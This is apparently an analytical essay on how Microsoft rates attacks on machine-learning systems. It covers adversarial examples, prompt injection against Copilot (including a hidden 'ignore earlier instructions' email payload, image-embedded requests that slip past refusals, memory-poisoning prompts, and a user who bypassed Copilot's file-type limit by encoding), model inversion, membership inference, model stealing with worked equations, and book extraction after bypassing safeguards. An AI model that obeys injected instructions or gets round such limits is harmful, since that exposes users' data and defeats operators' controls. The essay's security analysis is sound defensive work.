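Some adversarial examples are objects or scenes in front of a camera. Marshall and colleagues describe shining colored light on a stop sign so that a self-driving car no longer recognizes it. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention glasses with a printed design that defeats face recognition, and an experiment in which a patterned 3D-printed object made a classifier confuse a turtle and a rifle.

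The Critical rating is easy to justify for the stop sign, since people could die. The comparison to remote code execution is hard to justify, because the attacker uses a lamp by the road and runs no code on the car. The entry also offers no specific defense. Marshall and colleagues attribute these attacks to unmitigated problems in the data and algorithms, and otherwise recommend traditional security practices.

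In reprogramming, a specially crafted query makes a model do a task its creator never intended. Researchers made an image classifier count squares, with its ordinary labels standing for numbers. They imagined an attacker using a cloud photo service the same way to solve the picture puzzles that keep automated programs from opening accounts.

Microsoft's own example is different because it requires only access, not a crafted query. Weak access controls let outsiders build a face recognition service into a harmful app, such as a deepfake generator. The recommended response is to close the offending account, and Marshall and colleagues say that staff are less likely to open a security incident, which is odd for a problem that can be rated Critical.

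### Who can alter the X-ray?

Siva Kumar and colleagues write that the X-ray attacker needs no special privileges and violates no access rule, because the altered image reaches the model the same way as a legitimate one. Adam Shostack objected on Shostack + Friends Blog in January 2020 that even an attacker who obtained the image file would need permission to write to the clinic's image store to put the altered version back. He also considered the alteration to be tampering, a traditional kind of misuse. He thought a diagram of the system and the attacker's position, or a precise definition of "misuse", would have made this clear.

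The taxonomy's claim holds for a public service that analyzes whatever scan a user uploads, while Shostack's holds for a hospital archive. His diagram would matter in practice because the hospital's first defense is to control who can write to the archive, a defense the public service lacks. Shostack acknowledged that analysts using STRIDE would probably not find perturbation attacks without special training, so a team would still need Microsoft's list of threats.

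### Prompt injection joins the category

The 2019 guidance has no entry for prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in a language model's input to make the model act against its operator's or user's intent. The closest entry is reprogramming. MSRC's August 2023 classification put prompt injection and altered inputs in the same category, called inference manipulation.

Microsoft called prompt injection "command injection" at the time, to make clear that getting text into a prompt isn't a vulnerability in itself. It counts as one if the text is an instruction that makes the model perform a completely different task, but not if the text is merely irrelevant. The instruction can also be in an image. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a model that accepts both text and images usually refused to produce illegal content when asked in text, but often complied when they laid the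 same kind of request over a picture.

It makes sense to put the two attacks in one category for rating, but they need different defenses. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarizes email. A scammer sends a message with a hidden instruction to ignore earlier instructions and output a malicious link. The attack works because language models often fail to separate the operator's instructions from the data they read. The hidden text is ordinary language, so a method that removes faint noise would leave it intact.

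### How the rating rule changed

Suppose Microsoft sold the X-ray software, and MSRC received reports of two attacks on it. One attacker alters someone else's scan in a hospital archive. The other alters their own scan, uploads it to a public service, and is the only person who sees the result.

| Rules | Another patient's scan | The attacker's own scan |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 guidance | Critical | Critical |
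| August 2023 | In scope, with higher severity | Out of scope |
| Since November 2024 | Critical or Important only if the result triggers a privileged action | No severity rating |

Under the 2023 rules, severity depended on who was affected. The hospital attack would rate higher because a doctor would see the false result and treat another person based on it, although Microsoft's announcement gave no exact grade. The reporter also had to show that the alteration consistently produced wrong answers, so a single misread scan would not have been enough.

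By November 2024 the test was narrower. In Microsoft's later table, an attack is Critical if it lets someone extract another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything, and Important if the user has to click something. An attack that only influences the output gets no severity rating and is treated as a content issue. A false "abnormal" on a doctor's screen would therefore go unrated. If the software automatically ordered a biopsy in the doctor's name, MSRC could call that a privileged action and rate it Critical, or Important if the doctor had to approve it. MSRC could rate the break-in at the archive separately under the ordinary bug bar.

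The table uses the same test for altered inputs and prompt injection. Microsoft probably wrote the test with assistants in mind. It suits an assistant that can read a user's mail and act for them, but an image classifier usually has no mail to leak or authority to misuse. As a result, an attack that Microsoft considered Critical in 2019 can now have no severity.

Manipulated output can matter in an assistant too. Microsoft found companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons to give the user's assistant hidden instructions to remember them as trusted sources or recommend them first. It identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and warned that they could bias advice on health and finance without the user knowing. An attack of this kind would get no severity rating unless MSRC treats writing to an assistant's memory as a privileged action.

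### Content issues and bias

The June 2026 text of the classification lists 11 content categories, including hate speech, self-harm, election integrity and malicious uses. MSRC decides only whether a report is in or out of scope and doesn't assign a severity. The false X-ray result doesn't clearly belong to any of the categories, including "information integrity," which covers content meant to deceive or manipulate public understanding.

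One category, fairness, covers biased outcomes and worse service for people because of their demographic characteristics. Shostack had been surprised in 2020 to find so little on bias in the review questions, the attacks or the accidental failures. His examples were face recognition that works less well for some races and hiring software that scores applicants differently when their names suggest a race.

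The taxonomy's entry on distributional shifts, where a system runs in conditions unlike those it was tested in, might cover bias, but he considered it a poor prompt because even representative data can carry bias. He also said three of the eight questions on customer harm were about trolling or bad publicity, and called them "very Tay-focused", after the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had corrupted. The later classification gives people a way to report bias, but it doesn't help responders decide how serious a case is.

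### Copilot flaws and bounties

Microsoft has published several advisories on flaws of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software. One of them, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dated 4 June, describes a command injection flaw that could let an outsider obtain information over a network. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and knew of no exploitation. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot SearchLeak Vulnerability That Could Expose Emails and Files*, the security company Varonis found that an attacker could put instructions for the assistant into a Copilot search link. One click on the link could have exposed emails, passwords and documents.

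Microsoft rated the flaw Critical although, according to its advisory, the attack needed user interaction, which would suggest a rating of Important under the AI table. Microsoft gives no reason, but MSRC treats the table as a guideline and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. It may also have used its separate classification for online services, where ratings depend on how confidential the data is. *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (7 May 2026), an earlier Microsoft advisory with the same title, gives the same Critical rating to a flaw that needed no interaction.

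Such flaws continue to appear. *CVE-2025-32711* (INCIBE, 2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's vulnerability database, records a command injection flaw in Copilot from June 2025, with a score of 9.3 out of 10. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 5 December 2026) reported three similar methods of stealing data, together called ReLeak.

The ratings also determine what Microsoft pays outside researchers. In 2023, it offered up to $15,000 for a Critical case of inference manipulation in Bing's chatbot, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft launches AI bounty program to find vulnerabilities*. The current consumer Copilot program pays up to $8,000 for such a case, compared with $30,000 for a Critical code injection flaw. Microsoft pays the highest award a report qualifies for, so a researcher whose prompt injection exposes private data could receive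 up to $12,000 for information disclosure instead.

In February 2025, Microsoft added awards for flaws rated Moderate to its Copilot bounty program (*Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program*). A program for Microsoft 365 Copilot in February and March 2026 paid only for flaws rated Critical or Important. Both programs exclude prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker.

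### Reports that MSRC declined

According to the security vendor TecnetOne, the security engineer John Russell reported four problems in Copilot, and Microsoft declined all of them. Russell used direct and indirect prompt injection to reveal the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. He also ran commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment and got around its limits on file types by encoding a forbidden file as text and having Copilot rebuild it.

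Microsoft replied that none of this crossed a security boundary, since the effects stayed within the user's own session and exposed nobody else's data. Russell countered that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs, so Copilot's behavior came from poor validation rather than an unavoidable limit of language models.

Russell's comparison suggests that Microsoft could fix the behavior, but not that the behavior could harm anyone else. Microsoft's decision is consistent with its published rules. In its current table, Microsoft explicitly states that extracting a system prompt isn't a vulnerability, although its 2023 announcement had listed it as one. The file trick is Russell's best case, because bypassing a security feature is rated Important by default under the ordinary bug bar. Whether that rating applies depends on whether the upload filter is a security feature or just a product restriction.

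*Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, by the security company Tenable, records a similar disagreement. In August 2025, Tenable reported through MSRC that a file's name could carry instructions to a coding assistant. The vendor answered that this was not a security issue because its Workspace Trust feature, which asks users whether they trust a project, should mitigate the problem. Tenable published its finding anyway. Workspace Trust relies on users judging correctly which projects are safe.

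### Threat modeling for generative systems and agents

The 2019 document is built around a list of attacks. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* instead advised teams to start threat modeling with what they need to protect, including users' safety and trust and the integrity of an agent's actions, and to decide what the system must never do. Mauri and Damiani had also argued for starting from assets.

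Teams should then map how the system assembles its prompts, since this process combines user requests, retrieved documents and stored memory. Microsoft now treats prompt assembly as its own security boundary.

Microsoft also advises teams to prioritize failures by impact alone, because multiplying impact by likelihood can make a severe but rare failure look negligible. A one-in-a-million failure happens 2,000 times a day in a product with two billion daily interactions. Likelihood determines the kind of response, with automated controls for frequent failures and perhaps human review for rare ones.

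The biggest change is in the defenses. Feature squeezing and adversarial training are meant to keep the model from being fooled, while the 2026 advice is meant to limit the damage when it is. Teams should mark outside content as untrusted, give the system only the tools it needs, require human approval for irreversible actions, and check outputs before data leaves the system. They should also log prompts and actions to trace failures to their source. In the X-ray case, the software could flag a scan but would need a radiologist's approval to order a biopsy. That approval step would not correct the false reading, and a radiologist who relied too heavily on the software might approve the order anyway. Microsoft lists such overreliance among the accidental failures that teams should plan for.

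The 2019 guidance remains in use alongside this advice. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, in a June 2026 copy, tells teams whose generative AI applications handle sensitive data to isolate outside inputs from system instructions, and it lists the 2019 guidance as the resource. The 2019 guidance has useful questions about untrusted data and access, but it doesn't explain how to separate instructions from data in a prompt.

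## Extracting training data and copying models

Even when a model answers every query correctly, an attacker may be able to use ordinary queries to reconstruct the training data, find out whose records were in it, or build a working copy of the model. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify all three as attacks that break no conventional access rules. In a fourth attack, the company that supplies the learning software breaches a customer's trust by using the software to recover the customer's data.

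### Reconstructing a face by inversion

Many classifiers return a confidence for each possible class as well as a label. In model inversion, the attacker chooses a class and searches for the input that makes the model most confident in it. If fᵢ(x) is the model's confidence that input x belongs to class i, the attacker wants

x* = argmaxₓ fᵢ(x),

which is the input x that makes fᵢ(x) largest. In a face recognition model each class is one person, so the search moves toward a picture of that person. The attacker starts with an arbitrary image, works out which small changes to the pixels would raise the confidence, makes them and repeats.

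In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart reconstructed recognizable faces from a name and access to the model. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then used each picture to pick the person out of a line-up. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that the workers were 95% accurate, but only skilled workers came close to that, on the best of the three models. All workers averaged above 80% on that model. They did worse on the other two, though still much better than guessing.

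An attacker who had downloaded the model could reconstruct many faces in as little as 1.4 seconds each. An attacker who can only send queries needs about 20,600 of them per face, according to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016).

Inversion can also recover a single private fact. Fredrikson and colleagues attacked a model trained on a survey about how people like their steak, which also asked whether they had ever cheated on a partner. The hosting service published how many respondents fell into each branch of the model. Using those counts, the attack identified people who had admitted cheating, with no false positives, if the attacker knew they had taken the survey.

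### Membership inference and the hospital example

Siva Kumar and colleagues illustrate membership inference with the example of researchers who predicted a patient's main procedure from attributes such as age, gender and hospital. The example is confusing because the model under attack was apparently built to make that prediction. In the paper they cite, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data.

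Suppose an attacker knows a patient's age, gender, hospital and procedure, and submits the first three to the model. The model predicts the correct procedure with 97% confidence, but gives about 70% for similar patients (both numbers are invented). The patient's record was probably in the training data, because models tend to give higher confidence on examples they were trained on. The researchers trained a second model to recognize such differences.

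The attacker learns nothing new about the procedure. But if the hospital had trained the model only on patients with HIV, finding a person's record in the training data would reveal that they have HIV.

### Copying a model by solving equations

Model stealing can be very cheap when the model is simple. Take a logistic regression that scores loan applicants on two features, x₁ and x₂. It returns the probability

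p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)),

where the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b are secret. Rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

Each exact answer is therefore one linear equation in three unknowns. Three queries determine the model completely, provided the three points don't lie on a straight line. In this invented example, the true values are b = −1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Exact p | Recovered value | p rounded to two places | Estimate after rounding |
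|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.268941 | b = −1 | 0.27 | b ≈ −0.995 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731059 | w₁ = 2 | 0.73 | w₁ ≈ 1.989 |
| (0, 1) | 0.377541 | w₂ = 0.5 | 0.38 | w₂ ≈ 0.505 |

Copying a model with d features takes d + 1 queries. The two-class models that Tramèr and colleagues tested took 41 queries on average, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service at the time.

Marshall and colleagues advise teams to round the confidence values they return, because most legitimate callers don't need several decimal places. In the example, rounding prevents an exact copy but still allows a very close one. Rounding hinders the attacker more when the model's confidence is very high. If w₁ were 8, the answer to the second query would be 0.9991, which rounds to 1.00 and makes the equation useless. The attacker could query (0.1, 0) instead, get 0.45 and estimate w₁ at 7.94. Further queries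 would reduce the remaining error.

Tramèr and colleagues found much the same. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on equation solving, and rounding to two or three weakened it without stopping it. Even when a service returned only labels, copying a simple two-class model took an average of 827 queries, and the copies agreed with the originals on more than 99% of tested inputs. Copying a small neural network took about 108,200 queries. Rounding may work better against inversion. Fredrikson and colleagues found that it could drastically reduce their attack's success, but they did not test an attacker who adapts to it.

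### The BigML result

Siva Kumar and colleagues also report that researchers copied a credit-risk model on BigML, a commercial prediction service, with 1,150 queries within 10 minutes. The attack, by Tramèr and colleagues, took 631 seconds, about half a minute longer. They ran it against a model they had set up themselves, trained on public German credit data.

That model was a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of questions. It had no equations to solve, so the researchers used path finding instead. Each of the tree's 26 endpoints returned a label and a confidence, and this pair was unique for all but two endpoints. The researchers changed one feature at a time and noted when the endpoint changed, which let them work out every question in the tree.

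BigML also answered queries that left some features blank, which made the search faster. Marshall and colleagues tell teams to answer only complete, well-formed queries. That would have raised the number of queries needed to copy this tree to 1,722, but it would not have prevented the copy. Rounding is a stronger defense for trees because it makes different endpoints look alike. Rounding to three or four decimal places severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees in the study.

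### Other defenses and how ready they were

Marshall and colleagues recommend defending against inversion with strong access control, query limits, checks that reject malformed inputs, and answers that contain only what the caller needs. Any competent team could have applied these in 2019. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, reconstructing one face would take three weeks, but no practical limit would stop an attack that needs three queries.

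The main defense they name against membership inference is differential privacy, which adds enough randomness to training that any one record hardly affects the result. Formally, a training method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, including a person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%. A smaller ε protects people better but usually makes the model less accurate. Marshall and colleagues called differential privacy "a nascent field at Microsoft" and recommended research into which methods worked in practice. In the meantime, they suggested dropout (switching off random parts of a neural network during training) and stacking several models, which they considered effective "to an extent".

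Differential privacy does not prevent model stealing. Tramèr and colleagues give the extreme example of a training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. This method is perfectly private, but an attacker can still recover the weights by solving equations.

In the 2019 guidance, a malicious provider supplies a backdoored algorithm, and the customer's data can then be recovered from the finished model. Researchers had reconstructed faces and text using only such a model. Marshall and colleagues propose homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, but describe it as an area of "little current investment" at Microsoft. It would keep the provider from reading the data during training, but would not obviously stop the algorithm from storing the data in the model. The provider could then retrieve the data if the customer later decrypted the model and opened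 it to queries.

### The 2019 ratings and the current ones

The last three columns give the ratings in the June 2026 copy of the MSRC classification, by the class of the training data or, for model stealing, of the model's design and weights:

| Attack | 2019 severity | Highly Confidential or Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion (now "training data reconstruction") | Important, or Critical for sensitive or personal data | Important | Moderate | Low |
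| Membership inference | None (a privacy issue) | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Model stealing | Important for security-sensitive models, otherwise Moderate | Critical | Important | Low |
| Provider recovering training data | Important for personal data, otherwise Moderate | No row | No row | No row |

The 2019 ratings are not entirely consistent. Personal data that a stranger recovers by inversion is Critical, but the same data is only Important if a trusted provider recovers it. Marshall and colleagues also seem to have been unsure how to compare model stealing with older attacks. They suggest "read-only tampering", which is close to a contradiction, or the disclosure of high-value information, and end the entry with a question mark.

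Microsoft sorts data into four classes. Exposing Highly Confidential data would cause significant business harm to the company or its shareholders, partners or customers, and exposing Confidential data would cause moderate harm. General data is business data not meant for the public, and Public data is meant for the public. These definitions leave some doubt about how to classify data on people who are not shareholders, partners or customers, such as someone whose details a company collected from the web.

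Microsoft now also rates the two results of model inversion separately. Inferring a private attribute, such as the answer about cheating, gets the same ratings as reconstructing a whole record. Inferring a property of the whole dataset, such as the share of records in a sensitive group, is rated Moderate at most.

### What Microsoft explains about the changes

In its August 2023 announcement, Microsoft sets out the principle of rating by data classification but doesn't mention the old ratings. It also distinguishes flaws that reveal data directly from those that let an attacker infer something about it. Neither point explains why a particular rating went up or down, so the reasons below are inferences.

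Microsoft may have lowered reconstruction from Critical because inferred data is less certain than stolen data, but that would count the uncertainty twice, since a report already qualifies only if the attacker can reach sufficient accuracy. Microsoft's classification for online services rates missing access controls that expose another customer's Highly Confidential data as Critical, yet the same record is rated one grade lower if an attacker extracts it from a model. The lower rating also fits poorly with Microsoft's separate advice on AI risk assessment, where Microsoft suggests that data of critical concern before a company adds machine learning should remain so afterwards.

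Microsoft probably raised the severity of model stealing because models had become so valuable. In 2019 the higher rating was for models with a security purpose, such as malware detectors, where a copy lets an attacker practice evasion offline. The change also has a technical justification, since attackers who have copied a model can carry out other attacks with fewer queries. Recovering 40 faces directly from a face recognition model would have taken about 800,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues first copied the model with 41,216 queries, then recovered all 40 faces from the copy.

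### System prompts

One of the Copilot reports that MSRC declined was about system-prompt extraction. In 2023, Microsoft still rated such findings by how confidential the prompt was. It generally explains such exclusions by saying that the impact is usually limited to the attacker. That doesn't quite fit here, because the exposed text belongs to the operator.

A likelier reason is that a system prompt is a poor place to keep a secret, since the model has to use the prompt while responding to the person who might want the secret. An operator who puts a password in a system prompt therefore can't expect MSRC to treat extracting it as a flaw, although MSRC might still act on the access the password gives. But extracting another user's input rates Important if the input is Confidential or above.

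### Books stored in language models

Recent experiments mostly used other companies' models, so Microsoft's ratings apply to them only by analogy. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. They recovered 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without needing to bypass safeguards, but only 4.0% from GPT-4.1. These were the best results; most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and the researchers mainly chose books that another model had already memorized. They notified the companies and waited 90 days before publishing, after which the method still worked on some of the systems.

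Safety training can hide memorized text without removing it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, which then reproduced up to 85–90% of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had never produced more than 26 words in a row from the test books. The 85–90% figure counts any match of five words or more, and when Liu and colleagues tested authors other than the one they had trained on, 77% of the matched text was in runs of fewer than ten words. However, copied passages of at least 50 words covered 69% of *Coraline*.

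Microsoft would presumably class a published novel as Public, so extracting nearly all of it would be rated Low. That rating is reasonable for a security team, but it leaves out copyright claims, which could cost the company far more than many security flaws. The results also weaken the case for the one-grade reduction for private data, because they show that reconstruction can be very accurate. They don't show that an attacker could recover a medical record that appeared once in the training data. Models memorize repeated text more readily, and famous books are widely copied.

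### Weak evidence of membership

Researchers often score membership inference by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks on models of up to 1 billion parameters. It worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The best attack scored 0.68 on *OLMo-Detect* (October 2026), a benchmark that closely matches training texts with outside ones. Both results support Microsoft's rating of Moderate or Low, and many such attacks might not meet Microsoft's accuracy condition at all.

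*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) reports a stronger attack that needs only a model's text output. On GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, it identified an average of 42% of training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of other texts. This weakens the 2019 advice to return less detail, since the attacker can estimate the hidden probabilities.

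How much an attacker learns depends on what they already suspect. If half of the candidate texts were in the training data, about 89% of the flagged ones would be correct. If only 1 in 100 were, about 8% would be. The low rating seems right for blind searches but too low for attacks by someone with good reason to suspect that a particular person's record was used, especially when being in the training data would itself reveal a diagnosis.

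### Copying by distillation

Large language models have too many weights for anyone to solve for them as in the loan example. Competitors instead use distillation, training their own model on a stronger model's answers. Developers do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had attributed to Alibaba another 151 million exchanges, made between May and July from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

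That month the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of similar campaigns in a joint advisory. Some of the advisory's details look wrong. It dates DeepSeek's copying from late 2024 to mid-2025, but it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025, among the copied models. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the accusations, though the scale it describes is hard to explain as ordinary use.

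These campaigns support a high rating for model stealing, since they show that rivals will put great effort into acquiring a model's abilities. They fit Microsoft's definition less well, because its example is a "functionally equivalent copy" and a distilled model may pick up only some of the original's skills. There is also no bug for MSRC to fix, because the service is doing what customers pay for.

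The 2019 defenses are of limited use here. The campaigns Anthropic described in February averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a per-account limit strict enough to stop them would also restrict ordinary customers. Rounding doesn't help when the competitor wants the answer itself. The agencies instead recommend watching for suspicious patterns across accounts and providers, and subtly altering answers to suspected copiers. Altered answers would make a stolen model worse, but they would also mislead legitimate customers wrongly suspected of copying.
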